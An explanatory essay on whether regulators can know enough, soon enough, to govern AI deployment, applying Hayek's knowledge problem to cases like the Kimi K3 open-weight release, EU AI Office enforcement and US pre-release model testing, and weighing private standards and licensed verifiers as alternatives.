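# Information and timing limits on regulating AI deployment, and whether private standards can fill the gap

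## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by setting rules for the companies that build AI systems and for the people and businesses that use them. One argument against giving that job to a central public authority is that regulators cannot learn enough about how people use AI, or learn it soon enough, to regulate that use well. A further claim is that private bodies, such as professional associations, standards organisations and licensed inspectors, know more and act sooner, and should take over much of the work. The first claim descends from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central economic planning. The second draws on more recent writing about voluntary rules and private inspection.

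The release of Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows who the parties are. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 (Krywko, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is close enough to the best American models to make Moonshot a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Within three days, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company stopped taking new subscribers. On 27 July it published K3's weights, the 2.8 trillion numbers that encode what the model has learned, which allowed other developers to download K3, adapt it and use it (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026).

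A deployer is a business, public body or professional that puts an AI model to use. One deployer, Harvey, is a San Francisco firm that sells AI tools to lawyers. Less than four weeks after K3's weights came out, Harvey had built its own model, Harvey Tenet, on top of K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

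Figures for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, give an idea of how many others build in this way. Constellation Research, quoting the model-sharing site Hugging Face, put the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, or about 6,000 a month, in the first seven months of 2026. By 1 December the total had passed 170,000, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to the number of deployers, because many derivatives are repackaged copies or models that hardly anyone downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026) exclude both from their count in *The ATOM Report*. They also point out that download statistics can understate use, because a company that runs a model on its own machines for a large business can count as a single download.

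The European Union's AI Office is the public agency that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On 24 August, the day after the Global Times article about Harvey, the Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

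Such an agency could make Moonshot test K3 for dangerous abilities before release. It could make the companies that rent out access to K3 check their customers, ask Harvey to show that Tenet's legal answers are sound, or leave that duty with the law firm that relies on them. The United States debated a cruder option, banning Chinese open-weight models altogether. Feng described that debate in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) one day after the weights came out. By September, American policymakers had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

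### From developer to deployer to user

Several parties are usually involved with a model. The developer trains it, and a hosting company may run it and sell access. A deployer builds it into a product or uses it in its own work, and a user gives it a task. Someone who never used the system may also be affected, such as the client whose contract a lawyer checked with Tenet. One company can have several roles in this chain. For example, Harvey deploys K3 and also supplies Tenet to law firms, which are themselves deployers.

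EU law divides duties along this chain, as 高 explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A provider, the EU's term for whoever develops and supplies a system, must design a chatbot so that users know they are talking to a machine, and must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images and sound. A deployer must inform the people affected by its use of the system. For example, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to target advertisements at them must put up a sign. Companies further down the chain can complain to the AI Office if they think a model's developer has failed to meet its duties on technical documentation, copyright or security.

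Such a division assumes that each party knows and can control the risks of its own activity. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies this assumption as explicit in British financial regulation and implicit in other regulatory systems. The assumption is easier to satisfy for a product that stays the same after sale than for an AI model, whose uses and risks can change in at least three ways after release.

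Developers update their models. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and had released GPT-6.2 by mid-November (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped work too soon. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, so even people with early access may not have tested the finished product. The new models reached OpenAI's own applications and the interface through which other companies build on them on the same day, 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). If a deployer switches to the new version, its product may behave differently from the one it tested.

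Giving a model new tools can change its risks even when the model itself stays the same. A model that could only give bad answers can also act on them once it has access to a company's email, files and payment system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the Mills Review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that delegating work to such a system can make it hard to tell which person was responsible for a decision. The paper argues that regulators can still hold firms accountable for what their autonomous systems do.

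A developer has less control over a model with open weights. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or add a safeguard for every user at once. Moonshot can't do either with a copy of K3 that someone else has downloaded, and whoever has the copy can retrain it for purposes Moonshot never considered. The computer scientist James Landay warned Krywko against confusing open weights with open source, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and history private. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe.

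### The instruments

Public and private bodies can use several instruments to govern this chain.

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as the EU's AI Act. Changing it takes another act of the legislature.
- An agency rule is a binding regulation that a public agency writes under powers that a statute gives it. It usually supplies detail that the statute leaves open.
- A private standard is a technical or management rule that a non-governmental body writes. It binds a company only if law, contract or custom makes it binding.
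- A professional code sets rules of conduct for the individual members of a profession, such as lawyers or engineers. Some professions can discipline a member who breaks the code and others have no such power.
- An audit is an examination of an organisation or a system against stated criteria. The auditor may work for the organisation or come from outside.
- Certification is a formal declaration that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, often after an audit.
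- A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a public agency.
- A licensed verifier, which American bills call an independent verification organisation (IVO), is a private body that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers or products against set safety outcomes.

Audits and verification are both part of what practitioners call AI assurance. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, assurance also includes attacking a system to find where it fails, scoring it against a benchmark, and having doctors or insurance adjusters judge whether it would work reliably in their field. Fathom is an American nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers.

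Lawyers also sort these instruments into hard law and soft law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses "hard law" for laws and regulations, and "soft law" for measures that nobody can enforce directly in court but that can still create obligations. His examples, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), include guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. Governments as well as private bodies create soft law. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found, to their surprise, that governments had set up more of them than any other type of body had.

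### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument for moving from public to private governance runs as follows.

1. The knowledge needed to regulate deployment well is dispersed and keeps changing.
2. A central regulator cannot gather enough of it.
3. A central regulator cannot act before what it has gathered is out of date.
4. Private bodies nearer the work know more and act sooner.
5. Those bodies will use that advantage for the public's concerns and not only their members'.

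The conclusion is that the public's concerns about AI deployment should move to private bodies.

The argument starts from Hayek's knowledge problem, the claim that the knowledge needed to coordinate a society is scattered among many people and that nobody can assemble it in one place. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates the claim in modern terms and stresses that such knowledge belongs to particular situations and often changes too fast for a central body to use. In the K3 case, Moonshot knows how it trained the model, and Harvey knows what it added and which legal tasks Tenet still gets wrong. A law firm partner may know which junior colleague trusts Tenet's answers too readily. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and some of it becomes outdated when the next version is released.

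The premise about gathering is separate, because an authority can sometimes collect scattered facts, as a census does. It also goes beyond information asymmetry, in which one party, such as a developer, knows something that another, such as a regulator, does not. A disclosure order may fix an asymmetry, but it is less useful when no single company has all the information. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures and agencies "cannot possibly gather" the vast, local and shifting information that fine-grained decisions about technology would need. The premise does not specify how much information is enough, which depends on what the regulator is trying to do.

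A regulator could gather the information it needs and still act too late. An agency might understand K3 perfectly in August but issue its rule after most deployers had moved to another model. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" to describe technology changing faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it.

The fourth premise moves from what governments lack to what private bodies have. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of current proposals, gives the advocates' reasoning that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition pushes them to keep their standards current. But speed and closeness don't ensure that a private body has a good purpose, since it could know everything about K3 and use that knowledge to protect the developers who pay its fees. The conclusion follows only if the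 fifth premise rules this out.

### Who argues for it and who resists

Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, make the claims about the limits of government most forcefully. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* is a recent example. Its author, Depp, argues that no level of American government can regulate AI effectively, because neither federal nor state regulators know what AI should become. The Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, reads Depp as saying that better data would not help, because uncertainty is part of innovation itself. Depp also argues that even if regulators had the knowledge, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control.

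Advocates of soft law tend to begin with timing. Marchant recalls taking part in discussions about nanotechnology in which some people insisted that only hard law would do. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. He presents soft law as better than waiting, not as a good system, and acknowledges that about two-thirds of the 634 programmes in his Carnegie Council essay had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

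A third group of advocates would keep the state in charge of goals through a regulatory market, a scheme developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The government sets the required outcomes, and licensed private regulators compete to supply the oversight. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) contains an early version. In the fuller account in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), each private regulator must show that its methods achieve the government's outcomes or risk losing its licence, so regulators do not compete on how well they protect the public. This version of the argument therefore depends on the government's ability to tell whether a licensee is meeting the outcomes, not on private goodwill.

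Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued for a related scheme he calls "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation. Hadfield would require developers to pay for private oversight, whereas Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme that gives AI companies a mark of trust and some legal clarity if they opt in.

Many who resist the conclusion accept much of the argument. One can consistently agree that regulators know too little and act too late but deny that private bodies know more, or grant that they know more but question whose interests they would serve. Dickinson accepts the knowledge problem and the pacing problem in full, yet wants neither a new agency nor a private substitute. He would rely on the general law of contract, fraud and liability for harm, which courts can apply to new technology case by case.

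Defenders of public regulation can argue that these difficulties come from how agencies now work. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026) proposes rebuilding regulatory institutions so that they constantly observe, learn and adjust. If that is feasible, the limits on information gathering and timing apply to today's agencies but are not permanent.

The Institute for Law & AI essay disputes the last premise instead. Under current bills, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. The essay proposes a remedy that is also largely private, in which developers would have to carry liability insurance and an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

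## Whether Hayek's knowledge problem applies to regulators

Hayek's argument was about socialist planning, so applying it to AI regulation requires further justification. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) replied that no board could ever have enough information to do this.

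### What Hayek argued

Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the relevant facts could work out the best use of a country's resources by logic alone. But the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people possess. Some of this knowledge is scientific, and Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to hold it, although someone would still have to choose them.

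Much of the rest is what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. These facts are useful only to someone who can act on them quickly. Statistics leave them out because compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

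Some local knowledge is also tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully put it into words. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, uses the economist Lynne Kiesling's broad definition, which covers things people don't realise they know, things they leave unsaid, and things they learn only during a particular dealing. For example, an experienced lawyer may sense that a contract clause is wrong before she can explain why.

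The man on the spot also needs to know something about what everyone else needs, and Hayek thought prices supplied that information. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and tin users elsewhere cut back or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, so their users adjust too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce and no one has had to collect all the facts.

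Hayek returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He said that an economy has "organized complexity", because results depend on how its parts connect as well as on what each part is like. In such a system, averages can't replace facts about the individual parts. His example was a ball game between evenly matched players. Anyone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find all that out. A spectator can still tell what game they are playing and what kinds of move to expect. Hayek called this more modest forecast a pattern prediction. He thought that modern computers could easily do the calculations for a precise forecast if someone could supply the facts.

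### Three kinds of ignorance

Debates about AI regulation often fail to distinguish between information asymmetry, dispersed knowledge and shared uncertainty about the future. Compulsory disclosure works well against information asymmetry, helps partly with dispersed knowledge, and hardly reduces uncertainty.

Information asymmetry is the easiest of these to fix, because a regulator with the right powers can demand, for example, the results of Moonshot's tests on K3. But the law has to clearly specify what companies must disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the Act's reporting duty depends on the meaning of "serious incident", which the Act explicitly defines only for AI systems and not for general-purpose models.

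A regulator can also write rules that give companies a reason to reveal what they know. Fryer applies this idea from economic theory to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. A regulator might, for example, offer developers a choice between frequent inspections and rare inspections with much higher penalties for an accident. A developer that knew its model was safe would tend to choose the second option, so the regulator could learn something about the model's safety from the choice. The method is less useful with a start-up that is still learning how its own system behaves and so doesn't know which option suits it.

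Disclosure can gather dispersed knowledge that people have written down. For instance, Harvey could report how often Tenet makes mistakes on each kind of legal task. American agencies also collect dispersed knowledge by publishing draft rules and inviting comments, as Kiesling and Lee note in Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*. Neither method captures much tacit knowledge, or facts that go out of date within days.

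Scholars disagree about how much the knowledge problem handicaps regulators. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that missing information can make it very hard to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. But he calls Hayek's claim that statistics cannot take account of time and place "a mystification", at least when applied to regulation. In his view, statistics can do this, and regulators who use them are not just guessing. He recommends that regulators learn more through public comment on draft rules, reviews of how existing rules have worked, and randomised trials.

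A reply on the economics blog Knowledge Problem notes that Sunstein also admits that statistics are inadequate for some purposes, and argues that Hayek's problem arises in exactly those cases. It adds that agencies get weak feedback. Someone unhappy with the office that issues driving licences has few other options, whereas an unhappy diner can eat elsewhere. Sunstein's argument is more convincing where a regulator only needs to know how common a harm is. For example, an agency can count the victims of AI-assisted fraud without knowing the circumstances of each case. The blog's reply is more convincing where a rule tells people how to do their work, because the right method may depend on details that statistics leave out.

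Uncertainty is different because nobody has the answer. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer can estimate next year's house fires from past records, but no such records exist for an ability that no model has yet shown. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies Knight's distinction to AI and says that even people inside the companies are still learning what their systems can do. A disclosure order can't reveal what nobody knows, but it can get a discovery to the regulator sooner.

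Kiesling and Lee find both dispersed knowledge and uncertainty about the future in Hayek. They argue that even an agency with all of today's knowledge would not know what technologies will emerge or how companies will respond to its rule. They want agencies to act through rules that are easy to revise, such as those with expiry dates or pilot programmes, rather than wait for certainty, which will never arrive.

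### From planning an economy to regulating AI

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, extended Hayek's argument to regulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982), Kirzner assumes that regulators are selfless and want only to give consumers what they prefer. Even so, they lack the prospect of profit that business people have when they spot a mistake. If the same item sells at two prices, a trader can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher, and the gap tends to close. Nothing similar leads officials to where a regulation has gone wrong.

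Kirzner thought a second problem was more serious. A rule may block a profitable activity that nobody has thought of yet. People are then much less likely to discover it, and no one will notice the loss. On this view, a regulation can do harm without causing any visible shortage or failure.

In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that people often discover AI's most important uses, and even its dangers, only by using it, so fixed rules would lock in early mistakes and prevent the discoveries needed to correct them. He would rely on customers, who can leave a company whose products are unreliable or unsafe.

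The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* (2025) takes a milder position, accepting that regulation can and does fix market failures. It says that regulators can't know for sure whether a particular rule will work, so they rely on rules of thumb, which often lead them to regulate too much in some places and too little in others. If that is right, the knowledge problem is a reason to expect errors in both directions and doesn't show that less regulation would be better.

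Depp's conclusion is stronger partly because he treats regulation as a kind of planning. He objects in his International Center for Law & Economics article that regulators don't know what AI should become. That objection would be powerful against an agency that decided which models Moonshot should build. But an agency that required Moonshot to check whether K3 helps people make biological weapons wouldn't need to know what AI should become. It would need to know what such help looks like and how to test for it, which is closer to the scientific knowledge that Hayek thought experts might have.

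Kirzner's own examples, which include the prices of milk and wheat, the supply of medical care and unsafe toys, show the same difference. An official setting the right price for milk would have to know what millions of people want and what every farmer could produce, while one banning a toy with poisonous paint mainly needs to know about the paint. Kirzner's point about blocked discoveries still applies to the toy, because a rule that listed every permitted paint could keep out a safer one that nobody had invented yet. A rule that banned paint above a certain level of toxicity would block fewer such discoveries.

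Hayek himself wanted some legislation. Sunstein's *Hayekian Behavioral Economics* (2021) opens with a passage in which Hayek calls preventing fraud and deception, "including exploitation of ignorance", a large and unfinished task for lawmakers. In his Nobel lecture, he compared good policy to the work of a gardener, who provides the conditions for plants to grow rather than shaping each one as a craftsman would.

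Many of Hayek's followers accept only general laws. *We can't regulate if we don't know*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, supports the ordinary rules against killing, poisoning and libel. It rejects AI-specific rules, arguing that even developers don't know what people will want to do with the technology. Depp may allow a little more, since the Committee for Justice says his International Center for Law & Economics article doesn't call for a regulatory vacuum.

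Governments often need further rules to make general laws effective. A law against poisoning people applies to restaurants, but most countries also inspect kitchens, because prosecution happens only after someone has been harmed. Compulsory tests for K3 would supplement a law against helping terrorists in a similar way. Hayek's support for general rules doesn't settle whether such checks are acceptable, though it does rule out an agency that issues detailed instructions for each use of a model.

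### Harms that prices leave out

The price of tin changes people's behaviour because anyone who uses tin has to pay for it. Many of the harms that prompt proposals for AI regulation fall on people outside the transaction. Suppose a criminal uses a downloaded copy of K3 to impersonate a pensioner's grandson and steal her savings. Her loss doesn't raise the price of K3 or of the computer it runs on. Depp's market discipline doesn't help her, because she was never Moonshot's customer and so can't take her business elsewhere.

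Market discipline is much more plausible between Harvey and the law firms that buy Tenet. Those firms pay for the product, can compare it with others, and suffer when it gives bad answers. Their clients are in a weaker position because they may not know the firm used AI. The Hayekian argument is therefore weakest where people outside the market bear the harm, since the price mechanism Hayek praised is missing there.

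An article from the Manhattan Institute replies with the example of pollution. Textbooks recommend taxing each ton of pollution by the damage one more ton would do if pollution were at the socially efficient level. But the regulator has no market price from which to learn that level, so he can't calculate the right tax. Even an official who knew that one more ton would do $10 of damage today would not know how far pollution ought to fall.

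The knowledge problem is a good argument against expecting a perfect tax. It is a much weaker argument for no tax, because a polluter who pays nothing behaves as if the damage were zero, which is usually a poor estimate. A regulator with a rough figure can improve on that estimate without finding the best level. Sunstein (2022), in *'We Test'*, also notes that economic incentives use what the private sector knows. The government sets the charge, and each company uses its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to cut the harm.

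### Whether the argument counts against private bodies too

Like a regulator, a private standards body is a committee that makes rules for other people. It has no market price for third-party harms, and it can't foresee inventions any better than a regulator can. If regulators are exempt from Hayek's argument because they don't plan production, so are standards bodies. Otherwise, a standards body that writes one rule for a whole industry faces much the same knowledge problem as a regulator.

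Hayek was unenthusiastic about giving such power to industry. He called the delegation of planning to organised industries a "halfway house" between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it, and he equated it with monopoly. Kirzner's reasoning adds another concern. The discovery process he values depends on newcomers being free to enter a market, and established companies that write the rules can gain by making them hard for newcomers to meet.

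Private bodies may still have an advantage if their members do the work they write rules about. A committee of lawyers who use Tenet every day would know things about its mistakes that no agency knows. But the same lawyers would have little idea how Moonshot trained K3, and a committee of model developers would know little about working in a law firm. Hayek's argument gives much more support to several competing standards that a company is free to reject than to a single committee whose standard the government makes compulsory.

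### A regulator with every file

Disclosure can fix some of a regulator's information problems but not others. Suppose the EU's AI Office received every file held by every frontier developer, including model weights, training data, test results and internal messages, and had enough staff and computers to make sense of them. The information asymmetry between the Office and the developers would disappear. The Office could check whether Moonshot had reported K3's scores accurately and run its own tests for dangerous abilities.

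A regulator would still not know what K3's developers had failed to find out, because the model's weights don't directly show everything it can do.

The files would also contain little about how people use open models. Moonshot can't see what someone does with a copy of K3 on a private machine, so it has no record to hand over. The Office could also ask for files from Harvey and the law firms that use Tenet, but it would still miss whatever nobody had written down, such as a partner's doubts about a junior colleague.

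The files would also lack information about the future. When Moonshot published K3's weights, its files could hardly have shown which companies would build on the model, or what for. No file could show how the public weighs AI's benefits against its harms, either. Hayek wrote that people pursue "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Patients might disagree about whether free medical advice is worth a higher risk of error.

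How much these gaps matter depends on what the Office wants to do. If it wants to know whether K3 can help someone make a biological weapon, it mostly needs facts about the model, many of which the files and its own tests would supply. If it wants to tell law firms how to check Tenet's work, most of the information it needs is outside those sources. For some purposes a pattern prediction is enough. The Office can expect that somebody will remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without knowing who or when, and that is reason enough to make developers plan for it.

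A private verifier with the same files would have the same gaps, apart from any work that its own staff had done.

### Whether AI loosens the limit

AI might itself help regulators gather and use dispersed knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the most detailed case that AI favours central control. It argues that AI turns tacit local knowledge into data that can be transmitted, and lets one decision-maker process far more of that data.

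One model describes a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain. If only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, she should own the café's equipment, because she will then benefit from the effort she puts into learning local tastes even if she falls out with the chain. If AI can record what she knows, headquarters can use it too and coordinate her café with the others.

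The result depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can process information from only K of them, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

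If headquarters can track only ten cafés in a chain of 100, and α is 0.2, coordination must make extra effort about twelve times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, making extra effort about 1.2 times as valuable is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retail. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store stocked. These companies collected some of the knowledge that Hayek expected to stay with the man on the spot.

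Unlike a regulator, Mrs. Fields and Walmart bought and sold at market prices and could see from their profits whether their instructions worked. Davidson argues that planning inside a company is viable only because outside markets supply those prices. The headquarters in the model also owns the cafés and shares in the gains, whereas an agency neither owns Harvey nor earns anything when Tenet improves. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts for similar reasons that a model of companies can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

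Goldfarb also thinks AI could decentralize decision-making. A chain's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge of, for example, marketing and supply chains. AI could make that knowledge available to a local owner, who would then no longer need the chain. If one person with AI can do what used to take a whole department, regulators will have to keep track of more people doing a wider range of things.

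Davidson's main objection is that AI can process information but has no access to knowledge, which people create by acting in a particular situation. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* similarly argues that the knowledge in a price doesn't exist until people bargain and trade, so no AI system could collect it in advance. This is a strong argument against having AI run an economy, but it matters less to a regulator who wants to know how often Tenet misstates a filing deadline, because those mistakes exist whether or not a market has priced them.

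Davidson also describes AI as learning from historical data. That description fits less well now that companies connect models to their email, files and payment systems. A connected model can record much of what happens as people work, including details that nobody would have put in a report, though it will still miss whatever people don't write down or say aloud.

Sunstein's *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) attributes the limits of AI prediction to missing data, not to a lack of computing power. He argues that no AI system could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because too many factors affected the outcome. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes another of his examples, in which 160 teams of researchers used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years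 of unusually rich data, but by Sunstein's account their models did only slightly better than chance. Because the difficulty is a lack of facts, more capable models alone won't remove it.

Sunstein concedes that AI could give accurate probability ranges for some outcomes, and that many of these ranges may narrow as AI improves. A regulator can often work with a range. To decide whether banks need better defences against cloned voices, for example, it needs a reasonable estimate of how many customers will lose money and how much, but it doesn't need to know which customers. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that AI will go further and predict whether a proposed rule will work. That is harder because companies and users respond to the rule and to each other, and Sunstein considers outcomes that depend on such responses the least predictable.

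In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that lack of knowledge was never the only problem with central planning. Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible. An authority with complete information would therefore be dangerous even if it made no errors. But Acemoglu pointed out that large AI companies centralise information themselves, and he concluded that people who share Hayek's preference for decentralisation may now need regulation to protect it.

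If Acemoglu is right about the companies, part of the knowledge problem becomes easier for regulators. When millions of people use a model on its developer's servers, the records of their activity are in one place. This turns dispersed knowledge into an information asymmetry between the developer and the regulator, which a disclosure order can reduce, subject to users' privacy. But downloaded copies of open-weight models such as K3 or Qwen can run where neither the developer nor a regulator can see them, so what people learn from using them stays dispersed, as Hayek described.

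## What regulators can and cannot find out about frontier AI

A regulator of frontier AI would want four kinds of information: what a model can do, what happens inside the developer before release, how the model is deployed and used, and what harm results.

A few companies hold most of the facts about what AI models can do and how their developers behave. Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Probably only a few companies meet both conditions.

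Facts about use are spread across everyone who builds on or uses a model, including the makers of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives. Facts about harm are spread even more widely, among victims, police forces, banks, hospitals and employers. Some victims never learn that AI played a part. The premise that the relevant knowledge is dispersed therefore fits use and harm well, but models' abilities and developers' conduct badly.

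Harvey may have given Tenet abilities that K3 lacked, and Moonshot would have no reason to know about them. But the most alarming abilities, such as finding ways into computer systems, usually depend heavily on the underlying model, so a regulator can look for them in that model.

### Testing by governments

Testing is the most direct way to find out what a model can do, and a small team of specialists can test a model without knowing how any particular law firm works. Britain has an AI Security Institute for this purpose. The American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

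The American centre tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, said it had carried out more than 40 evaluations before release, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order*.

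The centre does this work with $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One of its directors arrived in April and left within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

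A second American channel comes from the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

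Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the framework. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, which leaves biological and chemical risks to the centre's separate agreements.

The government finished the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The companies' position is also slightly unclear from the outside. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House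 announced no agreements, though both reports could be true.

Calling the framework "voluntary" understates the government's power. In June, before the framework existed, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Forlini, this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for Yicai that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, with officials approving each one. Gao quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

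These episodes are good evidence that a government can obtain the most advanced models before the public does, but weaker evidence that it can do so in an orderly way. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and what justified the controls on Anthropic. They wanted clear, public rules in place of changing instructions.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open-weight models such as K3. Any agency with enough computers can download K3 and test it without Moonshot's permission, so a regulator may find it easier to learn what an open model can do than what a closed one can. But the agency can do this only after release, when anyone else can download the model too and nobody can recall it. Testing before release is therefore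 most valuable for open models, which the framework exempts.

### What a test result can establish

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a good measurement of its abilities. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by giving people and models the same tasks, mostly in software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

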